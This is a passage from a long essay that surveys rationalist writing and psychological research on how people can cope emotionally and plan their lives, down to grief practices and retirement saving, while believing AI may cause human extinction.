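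The example also depends on how much the gamble destroys. If going all in won more than 29% of the time in the better position, it would again be the better move overall. A gamble therefore makes sense for a player in trouble when she is very sure that caution will fail, or when the gamble would leave most of her other chances intact. Jones met the first condition. He could see Ruel's creatures and count the damage they would do, so he had almost no reason to think he might be fine.

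The case for caution can get stronger as the position looks worse. Suppose holding appears to win only 0.1% of the time, while going all in wins 1% of the time whether or not the position is better than it looks. If the rest of the example is unchanged, a 1.1% chance that the position is better than it looks is enough to make holding the better choice. Someone who thinks every known plan is nearly hopeless should expect much of any real chance of success to lie in possibilities she has misjudged or never considered. She therefore has good reason to protect those possibilities, even though in despair she may be tempted to gamble them away.

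*Success without dignity* describes one way the situation might be better than pessimists think. It might be cheap and easy to make AI systems of roughly human ability do what their builders intend. They might then greatly outnumber the misaligned ones, which would help people deal with the more dangerous AI that comes later. The essay also says alignment could plausibly be fiendishly hard. A pessimist who gives the easier case even a modest probability should check whether her preferred emergency measure would spoil it.

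Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but he didn't think this counted against his framing in particular, since people who want to increase dignity face the same difficulty. He expected that in most futures where humanity wins, some people will have worked out what the outs were and played to them. He said he didn't currently know of any, but he was working on things that outs might require, in the hope that somebody would come up with a good one.

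That is sensible, but it is closer to Yudkowsky's preparation for an unknown miracle than to what Jones did with his Char. The second commenter thought people should drop the slogan if the advice amounts to learning more about the state of the game. Even Wizards of the Coast gives different advice to players who can't identify their outs. It tells them to keep the game complicated, for instance by accepting some damage to keep more creatures on the table, so that more unexpected things can happen. It also tells them not to concede, partly because they might draw a card or combination they hadn't thought of.

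Turner had proposed something similar for people. Money, skills and strong institutions are useful for many goals, so he thought good plans in a probably doomed world would look a lot like good plans in a hopeful one. He wanted to train many alignment researchers even if nobody could yet see a promising line of research, because a breakthrough might come later and people would have to be ready to develop it.

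Holding on can also give people time to create an out. *New cause area* calls a pause or slowdown of AI the top priority but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out". The out it proposes is to use reproductive genetics to raise human intelligence, producing a generation better able to solve the problem. An extra decade might help a civilisation a great deal if it used the time well, even though an extra turn helped very little in Jones's game.

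Another commenter challenged the assumption that all losses are equal. In many games the worst win is better than the best defeat, so a losing player should take her best out however slim it is. In life the size of the chance matters. A drastic measure may be worth a lot of suffering if it improves humanity's prospects by 2 percentage points, but may not be if it improves them by 0.02. Someone who looks only for the best out will choose it in both cases. People also have to live through the years before a catastrophe, and those years can go well or badly.

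### When everyone plays to a different out

A Magic player makes all the decisions for her side. Arnold expected that a hundred people trying to play to their outs without shared leadership would do a lot of random things that often worked against each other. For example, one group might help a careful AI company get ahead of its rivals while another campaigned to slow every company down.

Interference between plans could greatly reduce the overall chance of success. If ten groups each have a plan with an independent 3% chance of saving the world, and the plans don't interfere with one another, there is about a 26% chance that at least one succeeds. If each plan reduces every other plan's chance by a fifth, the total falls to about 4%, barely more than the 3% one group would have alone.

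The same figures show why people might want to work on different outs when their efforts don't clash. *FAQ*, a 2026 post that defends work on raising human intelligence, recommends treating that work as one part of a varied portfolio, partly because nobody should be very confident that AGI will arrive within a decade or two. It also asks readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or join a much more neglected field. A bet on slow AI progress will probably fail if AGI arrives soon, but it needn't get in the way of people who are preparing for that.

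Arnold also suspected that the slogan gave him only the illusion of a strategy and a philosophy of life, since it didn't direct his attention anywhere useful. He worried that readers had welcomed it mainly because it was less depressing than "die with dignity". He was willing to change his mind if people who followed it did sensible things.

Ladish replied that people failing to look for good plans was a bigger problem than people coming up with dangerous ones. He wrote that Yudkowsky was excellent at finding the flaws in other people's plans, but that this did little to motivate anyone to make better ones. On that view, some comfort is useful if it gets people to start looking. Comfort may be all a researcher needs if she already has a promising project but can't face working on it. A newcomer who doesn't know where to begin would still need someone to tell her what a real out might look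 like.

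## Can mood be separated from the odds?

Yudkowsky's dignity points and Ladish's outs change what a discouraged person aims for or pictures. Other writers leave the goal and the estimate alone and ask whether a grim estimate has to come with a grim mood. Years before either essay appeared, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, answered that question in "Detach the grim-o-meter." He posted it about ten years ago, under the name So8res, as part of *Replacing Guilt*, a series on working hard on large problems without using guilt as motivation.

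### What grimness is for

In the essays just before it, Soares had urged readers to face how bad the world is and draw resolve from it. He then worried that they would picture him with his jaw set all day. He had met many people who thought that anyone who sees the world is in deep trouble must feel more and more grim, like a film detective who can't relax until he has rescued a kidnapped child. Soares says these people have an internal "grim-o-meter" that they dutifully try to match to the state of the world. They turn it up a little when they might fail a class, and again when they hear about an earthquake in Nepal. They may feel guilty if the grimness wears off too soon.

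He thinks this is a terrible plan, partly because the meter is so coarse, with about seven settings, or twelve at most. Twelve settings might be enough for a detective to follow one case, but they can't register the lives of billions of people and humanity's whole future. Recalibrating the meter doesn't help. If it measures how bad things are in absolute terms, it will stay at maximum until humanity is safe. If it measures ups and downs within the normal range of human affairs, a person's mood will swing with events that hardly affect her day, such as a fall in demand in China.

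Soares thinks grimness is useful only as a response to immediate circumstances. It helps someone buckle down when her work gets harder, and she should let it fade when she can rest. At other times she may need to be curious, playful or calm. He admits it would be a little weird to look at the worst facts, feel cold resolve and then enjoy a picnic, but says people can do it.

His argument applies to AI risk. A researcher who puts p(doom) at 98% and ties her mood to it will feel the same every morning, so she can't use that feeling to decide whether to work hard that day or take it off.

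But people may not be able to separate their mood from the odds at will. One reader who was struggling with this asked other LessWrong users for advice. One suggested checking for a hidden belief that feeling bad about a problem helps to solve it, since feeling bad may only show other people that you care. Another thought the real answer was to start working on the state of the world.

Detachment may also make people less likely to work on global problems. *narrative optimism vs epistemic optimism* compares people to neurons, which can each specialise and rely on the others, and argues that nobody should take on the weight of all global suffering. But it also acknowledges that global problems are neglected partly because people keep to their own roles. Soares's advice is safest for someone who has already decided to work on the problem and no longer needs distress to get started.

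### Peace without hope

Johannes Mayer's "Being at peace with Doom" (2023) makes the bolder claim that a person can believe that doom is coming and that nothing she does will matter, feel at peace, and still work hard to prevent it. Mayer chose this extreme case deliberately, reasoning that someone who can work calmly with no chance of success should be able to do so with a small one.

Mayer treats deliberate reasoning and feeling as separate parts of the mind. Deliberate reasoning looks for the action that would do most to prevent the catastrophe. More automatic processes produce aversion and craving, and one of them makes people miserable when a plan looks futile, which steers them away from it. Mayer says people can quiet these feelings without changing their reasoning, but they have to stop wanting the doom to go away and stop clinging to slim hopes. They still face the facts, and they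 don't redefine success, which is what Mayer thinks Yudkowsky and Duncan Sabien do.

Mayer points out that people enjoy survival games in which their character always dies, though he grants that players can see themselves making progress. He also describes a match of the strategy game Zero-K that he was sure he had lost. He had no resources left and could build only boxes of dirt, but he kept defending his base until his opponent grew careless, and he won. The story shows that he can persist without hope, but it isn't an example of someone working well on a futile task, because he was wrong about his chances.

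His account of his own experience is more relevant. In an update of 30 April 2023, he wrote that he had regularly been dejected before he found the technique and no longer was, although he still often thought about doom. He credits meditation, including an instruction in Sam Harris's meditation app to "give up the struggle", and admits that he hasn't managed to explain how to do it.

One commenter objected that it makes no sense to forget what the work is for. The commenter wrote that people should adopt whatever state of mind lets them suffer less and do more, but that someone who knows a project has literally no chance should switch to one that does, because just trying earns no dignity points. Mayer agreed, and said that his method doesn't involve forgetting, since people cut their emotional tie to the doom but keep thinking about how to prevent it.

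That answers the objection in principle, but in practice people often notice that a project is making no progress because it feels futile. Anyone who quiets that feeling needs another way to notice, such as a set date to ask whether the project is still their best option.

### Deciding to stay sane

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. Yudkowsky (2025) answers in full in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, describing three methods that he expects almost nobody to be able to copy.

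The first comes from writing fiction. Going mad as the world ends is a stock pattern in stories, and Yudkowsky finds it too obvious to write or to live out. He began refusing such patterns at around the age of nine, when he decided that being a clever child wouldn't turn him into Raistlin Majere, an embittered wizard from fantasy novels. He argues that an intelligent character has no reason to increase his own distress to make a scene more dramatic.

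Yudkowsky's second method is to remember that the catastrophe isn't about him. Long ago he met someone who expected to build AGI. After they talked, the person began agonising about having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky didn't think they had come anywhere close, but he rolled his eyes because they had found a new way to make the story about themselves. Yudkowsky had spent his own teenage years trying to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He later reviewed the mistake and changed how he made decisions, but made no great show of regret because he had work to do.

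The third method is to decide to stay sane. Yudkowsky explains it through a trick for getting out of bed, which he rarely uses. He pictures himself getting up in a few moments, puts that picture in the place where his mind stores its next action, and lets it happen. He thinks the picture is a plan that feels like a prediction, because the brain has reused some of its predictive machinery to control behaviour, and whatever that machinery predicts becomes the default action.

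Yudkowsky suspects that many breakdowns follow a script people have written for themselves. Someone who keeps telling herself that anybody would fall apart in her position may make falling apart her default response, and then do it when bad news comes. He therefore refuses to write any script in which he does something stupid or dramatic as the end approaches.

This differs from making something true by believing it, which Yudkowsky regards as lying to oneself. Suppose a woman has stayed in bed after her alarm on nine of the last ten mornings. If she tells herself that she is 90% likely to get up today, because believing it might help, she has changed her forecast without any evidence. She could instead use the picture of getting up as her plan, which changes what she is about to do. Her honest forecast may then rise too, but only because her plan is different. For the same reason, Yudkowsky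 won't summarise his method as deciding not to expect to go insane.

But plans and forecasts are hard to keep apart. One commenter pointed out that people often have to predict some of their own choices to make others. A researcher considering a five-year project needs to judge honestly whether she will still be coping in the third year. She can refuse to script a breakdown and still think one is possible, in which case she should keep some savings and know which doctor to call.

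Yudkowsky doesn't claim that his method removes all suffering. He allows that some suffering may be as direct as the pain of touching a hot stove, which doesn't depend on what a person expects. For suffering caused by a shortage of a neurotransmitter, he recommends medication if it exists. One commenter had no plans to go insane but was still anxious about everyone dying. The commenter used to sleep badly after reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, before bed, and solved the problem by no longer reading it. The commenter saw nothing in Yudkowsky's essay that would have helped.

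Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought that people facing the end of the world might do nothing they could recognise as crazy and still have no idea what a sane response would be. Someone whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on a lasting world won't know what to do with her life once she expects the world to end. Sotala argued that staying sane therefore requires knowing what to do as well as what to avoid. Yudkowsky replied, "Base plan: Stay still, die quietly." He wrote that this is already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of an even better plan can switch to it.

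The reply helps someone tempted to do something reckless, since doing nothing is better and always possible. It doesn't help the person Sotala described, who has lost her reason to do anything. Sabien and Gretta Duleba address her problem more directly in their essays on what to count as success. Another commenter argued that people can also lose their sanity quietly, by pushing away information that might upset their views. The commenter's example was Yudkowsky's contempt for journalists. If one of them had sincerely wanted to understand the danger, Yudkowsky would have thrown away a chance to influence the public debate.

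### Should feelings fit the facts?

Soares, Mayer and Yudkowsky judge emotions largely by how useful they are to the person who has them. Many people feel that this misses something. If a man says that everyone he loves will probably be killed and then goes cheerfully to a picnic, they may suspect that he doesn't believe it or doesn't care.

*on missing moods and tradeoffs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an argument of this kind, using immigration as an example. According to the post, reasonable people who want to restrict immigration should feel anguish at wasting an opportunity to end poverty, and restrictionists who don't are probably just xenophobic. A reader replied that restrictionists may not believe open borders would do so much good, and that people needn't feel anguish about every trade-off. The reader thought someone who gives to charity does better to set a budget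 once than to agonize over each purchase for herself.

A commenter on Mayer's essay thought that a missing mood also arouses suspicion in debates about AI. When someone calmly argues that a technology could kill everyone, listeners often conclude that he doesn't believe his own argument. The commenter thought righteous fury could therefore be more persuasive than calm and healthier than hopelessness. Mayer answered that he tends to distrust people who argue angrily. He also feared creating a crowd of outraged supporters who couldn't explain the case.

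In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished two senses in which an emotion can be "appropriate". As Yao explains, it can be morally proper, or it can be fitting, meaning that it represents its object accurately. Envy is fitting when a rival has something good that you lack, even if it is wrong to be envious. A review of the pair's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke. Amusement may fit because the joke is funny, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

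It would be a similar mistake to conclude that a researcher is safe because dread does her no good. Dread can also fit her situation without her having to feel it all day. Soares can therefore agree that dread is a fitting response to extinction and still advise her not to keep it going. The man's cheerfulness needn't be a problem either, because it is about the picnic. It would be unfitting if it were about the end of the world.

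The two sides still disagree about whether fit alone gives someone a reason to feel an emotion. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought it doesn't, and wrote that even a woman recently widowed after a happy marriage shouldn't feel bad about not being sad. Others would say that a widow who never grieves has failed to take in her loss, however well she functions.

Their view is harder to apply to extinction. A fitting emotion is supposed to be proportionate to its object, and nobody can feel grief in proportion to eight billion deaths. The most anyone could reasonably ask is some grief at some point, which leaves plenty of time for enjoyment. Calm isn't always more useful, either. *Short- and long-term effects of emotion up- and down-regulation* notes that intensifying a negative emotion can help a person cope with a threat.

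### Can people change a mood and keep the belief?

The closest thing psychologists have studied is cognitive reappraisal, which means changing how you think about a situation in order to change how you feel. *Resting State Cortico-Limbic Functional Connectivity and Dispositional Use of Emotion Regulation Strategies* describes two forms, reinterpretation (giving the event a different meaning) and detachment (looking at it as an uninvolved observer would). A nervous flyer who decides that turbulence is harmless has reinterpreted it and changed her belief about the danger. If she instead pictures herself from outside, as one worried passenger among two hundred, she can leave her estimate of the danger unchanged.

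*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. The table gives the average effect of several strategies in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean emotions changed in the intended direction.

| Strategy | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Taking a different perspective | 0.45 |
| Reappraising the event | 0.36 |
| Hiding the outward signs of emotion | 0.32 |
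| Distraction | 0.27 |
| Reappraising the emotional response | 0.23 |
| Suppressing the feeling itself | −0.04 |
| Suppressing thoughts of the event | −0.12 |
| Concentration | −0.26 |

Taking a different perspective had the largest effect of these, which makes it useful for anyone who wants to feel better without revising her estimate. The effect, 0.45, is only moderate, and puts the average person who used the strategy ahead of about two thirds of the comparison group. Trying not to feel the emotion, or not to think about its cause, didn't work. *Emotion Regulation*, a textbook chapter, breaks down the results of Webb and colleagues by type of measure and shows that changing one's thinking (reappraisal) affected reported feelings and behaviour, but had no significant effect on physiological measures such as heart rate.

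Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic are closer to the case of AI risk, because the danger was real and the participants couldn't end it. *A Multi-Country Test of Brief Reappraisal Interventions on Emotions* (2021) randomly assigned 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions to one of two reappraisal exercises or one of two control conditions. In one exercise, people learned to see the situation differently, and in the other they looked for something good that could come of it. Both exercises reduced negative emotions and increased positive ones without weakening people's intentions to take precautions against the virus. If the participants had cheered up by deciding that the virus was harmless, they would probably have planned fewer precautions.

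The exercises may transfer only partly to AI risk. People could expect the pandemic to end, and some found good in it, but nothing good comes of extinction. Detachment doesn't depend on expecting a bad situation to end or finding good in it.

Other reviews are less encouraging. *The efficacy of stress reappraisal interventions on stress responsivity* pooled 36 samples from 14 studies in which people faced something stressful, and found no significant overall benefit. *Cognitive reappraisal in mHealth interventions to foster mental health in adults* found an average effect of 0.34 across 30 trials of training by phone and similar devices. Most trials had a high risk of bias, and most of the programmes taught other skills besides reappraisal.

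Some evidence also supports Mayer's belief that meditation helped him. *The effects of mindfulness‐based interventions on emotion regulation/dysregulation* combined six trials and found that mindfulness training improved reappraisal, with an effect of 0.65. The participants had diagnosed mental health conditions, so the figure may not apply to a healthy person worried about AI.

### Does low mood make forecasts gloomier?

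Mood may also affect belief. The blog post *shite world day*, written in low spirits, describes a day when the whole world seemed small and unpleasant. The writer knew the trouble was internal, because everything had looked different two days earlier and the world doesn't change that fast. But the gloom still felt like a fact about the world, and the post adds that this illusion is harder to recognize when a low mood lasts for months.

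Gloomy people tend to make gloomy forecasts. *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure* tests a questionnaire designed to measure the biased expectations that go with symptoms of depression. The questionnaire asks people to estimate the chances of good and bad events. One main factor accounted for less than half of the variation in their answers, so other things matter besides general optimism or pessimism. In *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia*, people who were more anxious about flying gave higher probabilities to bad events on a flight. The correlation was strong (0.65), but it can't show whether fear raised their estimates, high estimates made them afraid, or both.

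*Delineating the Role of Negative Verbal Thinking in Promoting Worry* describes an experiment with about 80 people who thought either positively or negatively about something that worried them. Both groups rated the feared outcome as almost equally likely, at 6.05 and 6.35 on average, but those who had thought negatively expected it to be worse, rating it 8.26 rather than 7.00. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small effect on judged probability, and a short exercise is much weaker than months of depression.

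With most worries, it helps to know that the outcome would be less terrible than it seems. That is unlikely to be true of extinction, so a pessimist mainly needs to know whether her mood is distorting her estimate of the probability. She can check by writing down her p(doom) on good days and bad days. If it rises whenever she feels low, even though she has learned nothing new, she should trust the bad-day figures less. A cheerful mood could also distort her estimate, so the good-day figures may be wrong too.

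## What counts as success if the world may be lost?

Sotala pointed out to Yudkowsky that staying sane doesn't settle what a person should do with her life. In February 2023 Duncan Sabien, a writer and teacher, and Gretta Duleba, a relationship therapist who later joined MIRI, addressed this problem in essays they wrote in parallel. In "A Way To Be Okay," Sabien looks for a way to define success so that a catastrophe can't take it away. Duleba describes how to grieve for a future and then get on with living.

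### Sabien's argument

Sabien starts from the idea that people can't lose an option they never had. He calls such options "fabricated" and explains them in a separate essay, *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options*. He writes there that he can imagine a world exactly like ours except that gyroscopes do nothing strange, but only because he doesn't know enough physics to see what else would have to change. People make the same mistake in hard decisions. His friend Taylor had spent years trying to help a partner, Kelly, who was severely depressed and often suicidal. Taylor saw the choice as saving Kelly or watching Kelly drown. Sabien thought Taylor might no longer be able to save Kelly, in which case the real choice was between letting Kelly drown and drowning too. Fabricated options do harm by making the best real option look bad.

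If somebody was always going to build a lethal AI in the 2030s, a thirty-year-old woman who expected to see 2080 was never going to live that long, though she may feel that AI is robbing her of fifty years. If she compares her life with the one she expected, everything she can actually do will look like failure.

Sabien also argues that good years count even if no more follow, so ten happy years with a daughter still count if parent and child both die in the eleventh.

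Sabien's last two claims are about motivation. He thinks people feel all right only when they have a plan they expect to work. Whether a plan works depends on its victory condition, which is whatever the person has decided to count as success, and he says this should be within her control. If a researcher puts humanity's chance of survival at 2% and her victory condition is that humanity survives, she has no plan she expects to work. Sabien suggests defining victory as having done "the best that I could throughout", given one's resources and position, which she can expect to achieve. In *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of advice, Scammell and DivineMango (2022, updated 2023) call the idea "Stoic-flavored", after the ancient philosophers who taught people to concern themselves with what they can control.

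Sabien's standard goes further than Yudkowsky's proposal, under which a researcher can work very hard and earn no dignity points. By Sabien's standard, she has succeeded if the project was a sensible choice and she did it well.

Some people feel all right without a plan they expect to work. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a memoir of conversations about AI, describes an alignment researcher at a party in 2022 who was excited about using a small, trustworthy AI to check a much larger one. He said cheerfully that he and his colleagues weren't "super hopeful" but were trying. The memoir also describes a PhD student who was miserable because he expected AI to kill him and nobody in his laboratory took the danger seriously. A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him. Both men may have quietly adopted a victory condition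 like Sabien's, but an absorbing problem and better company would explain their good spirits just as well.

### Does this dodge the loss?

Sabien writes that the end of the species would still be "really quite traumatic", and claims only that it wouldn't destroy a person's sense of who she is. A reader might suspect him of redefining success so that he can't fail, but his admission of the loss counts against that.

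Soares seems to take the opposite view from Sabien, but they are mostly answering different questions. In a passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote from the end of *Replacing Guilt*, Soares writes that "we will be measured only by what actually happens". When a surgeon operates well and the patient dies, she can believe both that she did her job properly and that the operation failed. She shouldn't conclude from the death that she is a bad surgeon, or tell the family that things went well. Sabien's standard is useful for judging conduct. The word "victory" is unfortunate, because it suggests that good conduct makes up for the result. The standard also can't be used to choose a plan, since doing one's best to prevent a catastrophe means caring about whether it happens.

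The argument about fabricated options is weaker. It works only if survival was never possible, and few people believe that. Even at a p(doom) of 90%, survival has a one in ten chance. Many pessimists also think that companies and governments could stop if they chose to. If so, a catastrophe would take away something people could have had, and calling survival a fabricated option would excuse whoever caused the catastrophe. Sabien himself warns against this kind of overreach, saying that a new term like his should prompt people to ask whether they are looking at an example, and shouldn't become a reason for helplessness, because there are often third options.

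The claim about good years holds up better, but it covers only part of what people value. A happy afternoon is worthwhile whatever happens later, but the value of a half-finished cure or a sapling planted for one's grandchildren depends largely on what comes afterward.

### How much is one's best?

"The best that I could" can be too lenient or too strict a standard. Suppose a researcher spends six months on a comfortable project that she suspects is useless. She was tired and discouraged, so perhaps it was the best she could do in that state, but if every weakness counts as part of her circumstances, she can't fail. The standard is too strict if she counts every hour she might have worked. Even if she worked fifty hours a week on something valuable and took only Sundays off, she would always fall short, because she could have worked on Sundays too.

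She can avoid both problems by deciding beforehand what doing her best means. She might commit to forty-five hours a week, real holidays, and a talk every three months with a colleague who will tell her if the project looks useless. She then judges herself by whether she kept these commitments and acted on what she knew at the time. She needs the colleague because she can easily fool herself in either direction.

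Anna Salamon, a long-standing member of the rationalist community, gives a reason to work far fewer hours than the maximum. According to Scammell and DivineMango, she argues that AI is an emergency in an important sense, but that most people wouldn't help more by burning out now than by working at a steady pace. On that view, someone who exhausts herself in the first year of a ten-year effort hasn't done her best.

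In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up making it more powerful, which makes the situation worse. Such a person could work sincerely for years and believe she was meeting Sabien's standard. Doing her best therefore has to include checking whether her work does any good.

### Grieving for an expected future

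Duleba opens *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023) with a nursery rhyme: look for a remedy if there is one, and otherwise "never mind it". She asks readers to sort their troubles into those they can control and should act on, and those they can't control and should accept. She puts most of any global catastrophe in the second group, even for a leading AI researcher. She writes that people who can't accept this may keep trying to control it and become anxious, or may become very angry or depressed.

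By acceptance she means seeing clearly how limited one's own role is and allowing oneself to grieve. The alternative is to go numb, and she thinks that people who stay numb for too long stop feeling much of anything. Most guides to grief are about someone or something in the past, so she describes how she grieves for a future:

1. She recalls in detail the future she used to expect, and what she loved about it.
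2. She acknowledges that it was never really hers, only a prediction.
3. She thinks about the world she now believes she is in, and notes as many differences as she can. Most are bad, but a few may be a relief.
4. She lets anger, fear, sadness and despair build up and subside. At the peak she wonders whether she can bear it, and so far she always has.
5. Tired but "clean", she looks after her body by stretching, drinking water or resting.
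6. She gets up and gets on with her life.

She repeats this as often as she needs to, since nobody can take in such a large change in one sitting. In between, she puts the grief aside to do other things. She describes the steps as her own practice and says other people may grieve very differently.

Duleba has three children, and writes that she can barely breathe when she looks directly at the possibility that their lives will be cut short. In a later speech (*For every ailment under the sun*), she adds that she physically can't keep up that intensity for long. When it fades, she notices that her children are still alive and that what she fears is in the future.

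The second step is close to Sabien's point about options that never existed, but Duleba still thinks there is something to grieve for. People build their lives around predictions, and losing one hurts even if it was always wrong. A couple who learn that they can't have children may grieve for years over children who were never going to exist.

One commenter disagreed that acceptance requires grief, calling grief an avoidable problem and saying that with enough practice a person can accept anything in one step, by saying that all is well. The commenter also warned against becoming so accepting that one never acts. Duleba's version guards against that better, because someone who grieves for a thing hasn't persuaded herself that it doesn't matter. But it won't work for everyone. One reader replied that they were still not okay after reading both essays.

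Dividing problems into those a person controls and those she can't influence is too simple for AI risk. A researcher who might raise the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point has some influence on the outcome but doesn't control it. She can sort more easily if she lists actions instead of problems. For example, it's mostly up to her whether she finishes an experiment by March, even though she can't control whether AI kills everyone. She can then accept that she doesn't control the outcome and still try to influence it.

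Once people have grieved, Duleba recommends that they set achievable goals that stretch them a little. The goals needn't relate to the catastrophe. Her own work at the time was helping people with relationship and sexual problems. She admitted this did nothing about AI, but hoped it made the world a little more worth saving. She also advises people to mix work and play evenly from now on, instead of working for decades in the hope of a reward at the end.

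### How to live in the meantime

Duleba suggests looking for a reason to live that is available this week. But people's enjoyment of this week often depends on what they expect later. In "A defence of slowness at the end of the world", the blogger Sarah writes that to be properly happy for a friend who gets engaged, she has to imagine decades of marriage. If she silently adds that everyone may be dead in two years, the news means less to her. Grief also depends on the future, since part of it is thinking about the many years without the person.

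She therefore wants to work in what she calls the Fast World, where AI changes everything within a few years, and live in the Slow World, where there is always next year. She admits this is a form of denial. She defends it partly because the Fast World makes her pity other people, such as teenagers on their way to school, unaware that their plans seem pointless to her. Their plans may not be pointless, and she doesn't want to see people that way even if they are. She also thinks a sense of dwindling time leads people to make decisions they regret, such as spending or drinking too much.

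"Dying with Whimsy", a 2026 LessWrong essay, recommends feeling the shortage of time instead of shutting it out. Its author expects radical change in one to four years and puts the chance of a bad outcome at about 50%. The author used to believe in delayed gratification and in never seeming strange, but now considers both a waste of whatever time is left. The essay encourages readers to take the trip, sing karaoke and wear the cat ears they always wanted. But it also tells them to do whatever useful work they can without burning out, keep their morals and avoid physical danger, because things might still turn out fine.

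Mowshowitz cares most about that last possibility. He thinks catastrophe is very likely, but tells readers to keep up a life that will still work if the future turns out to be normal. He says people who don't prepare for a normal future will worry about it, lose touch with those around them and find it hard to admit a mistake. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage, since a loan due in 2033 gives a borrower little extra to spend if she intends to repay it. He also doubts that living for pleasure works, because it may be fun for a month or perhaps a year but then feels empty.

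That argument depends on how long people think they have. In 2023 Mowshowitz could say that even the most extreme forecasts left enough time for people to suffer the consequences of reckless living. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay has since asked for an update, because the slow scenarios it described now look less likely. If someone expects the end within two years, a good year before reckless living starts to feel empty is half the time they have left. Mowshowitz's stronger argument, that their forecast may be wrong, doesn't weaken as forecasts get shorter.

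These writers disagree more about mood than about behaviour. A night of karaoke does almost no harm if the world survives, so anyone who would enjoy it should go, whatever their p(doom). Sarah could go without thinking of it as one of her last chances. An estimate of p(doom) matters for choices that are expensive or hard to reverse.

Having children is the hardest of these. Mowshowitz favors it for almost everyone, partly because he would rather exist for a while than never exist, which is Sabien's point about good years. Commenters on *Mourning a life without AI* disagree. One would hate to feel helpless to protect a newborn, and expects a child would leave them less time to reduce the danger. Another thinks it is wrong to create someone whose life you know will be shorter than average. A parent may agree with Sabien that short lives can be good and still be unable to bear watching their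 child's life end.

### Saving for retirement at 30% and at 90%

Mowshowitz recalls that RAND Corporation employees, who planned American nuclear strategy, were known for not paying into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. The cheerful researcher in *No one in my org puts money in their pension* said that all his colleagues took the smallest pension their employer allowed. Others in the field still save, and one joked in reply that anyone who works on preventing catastrophe can think of a pension as a performance bonus.

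*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes multiplying what you would otherwise save by your estimate of the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire. This chance isn't the same as one minus p(doom). Someone with a p(doom) of 30% might be sure that AI will arrive before she retires and make all the survivors rich, in which case she would save nothing under this rule.

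In the simpler case, the only alternative to catastrophe is an ordinary retirement. A woman of 35 earns $60,000 a year after tax, will retire at 65 and would normally save $12,000 a year. At a 30% p(doom), she has a 70% chance of needing the money, so under the rule she would save $8,400 a year. At 90%, she would save $1,200.

The second figure is probably too low. If she turns out to need the money, she will have a tenth of the savings she wanted, and poverty in old age is much worse than a slightly tighter budget now. Economists often represent this by assuming that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone who has half as much to live on. The best ratio of saving to spending is then proportional to the square root of the chance that she will need the money. She would normally save 25 cents for every dollar she spends. At a 10% chance, the square root is about 0.32, so she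 should save about 8 cents.

| p(doom) before retirement | Yearly saving under the simple rule | Yearly saving if poverty counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 30% | $8,400 | $10,400 |
| 90% | $1,200 | $4,400 |

At 30% she should save nearly as much as anyone else. At 90% she can reasonably cut her savings by more than half, but not to zero. The post notes that people may need to save somewhat more than its rule suggests.

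Her answer also depends on when she expects the catastrophe. If she thinks that nearly all the danger falls in the next five years, she could stop saving for those five years. If she survives and her investments grow by 4% a year after inflation, her retirement fund will end up about 26% smaller than it would have been. She could make up the difference by saving about $16,200 a year for the remaining 25 years. That would be unpleasant but possible, whereas she could need much longer to recover from five years of heavy borrowing.

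Retirement saving also ties up less money than people assume. Jeff Kaufman explains in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that Americans with a Roth 401(k), a common workplace retirement account, can often withdraw their own contributions early without tax or penalty by first moving them to another account, though they may have to leave their job to do so.

The model leaves out worlds in which AI transforms the world and people survive. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* tells readers to take the family trip to Italy now, because in 2040 they will probably be either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. A commenter replied that $1,000 might grow to $1,000,000 by then and buy things that don't exist today. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also rejects the idea that money will stop mattering. A person who expects AI to take her job before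 it does anything else has a good reason to save more than usual.

### Readers who are unsure

Much of this advice suits people who are nearly certain of doom, but many of its readers aren't. One commenter on "Dying with Whimsy" worried that talking as if doom were almost certain is counterproductive, especially when the emotional advice depends on that prediction. The commenter cited Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" as another example, and thought everyone should instead learn to be okay with the possibility of disaster while still working to avoid it.

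Duleba's steps for grieving show the problem. If someone's p(doom) is 90%, the future they used to expect has mostly gone, and mourning it helps them adjust to what they think is coming. At 30%, that future is still the most likely one. If they follow the steps as written, they will practise living in a doomed world that they probably aren't in, and may stop preparing for the more likely future. They could still grieve over the danger itself, as parents do when a child has an illness that most children survive. Duleba's advice later became more cautious. In 2023 she wrote that traditional career and retirement planning was unlikely to serve people well, but in the later speech she says it is hard to know whether the old strategies will keep working. She also adds "if you possibly can" to her advice to stop doing things you hate.

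Advice written for optimists can also fail people who think the risk is high. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues that people have always been too receptive to claims that the end is near. It compares a 2% risk from AI with the 14% chance of dying of cancer, which hardly anyone treats as a reason to abandon their plans. Scammell and DivineMango think its main argument needs a near-term risk below about 40%, so it might help the woman who puts the risk at 30% but not the woman who puts it at 90%. Another post is titled *You will be OK*. Commenters objected that nobody can honestly promise this, and one suggested "act like you will be OK" as a better title. The post now says that readers will most likely be OK and should spend most of their time acting on that assumption. One reply pointed out that a good outcome can be likely and the remaining risk still large.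 Someone who is 70% sure that her house won't flood should furnish it and also buy insurance.

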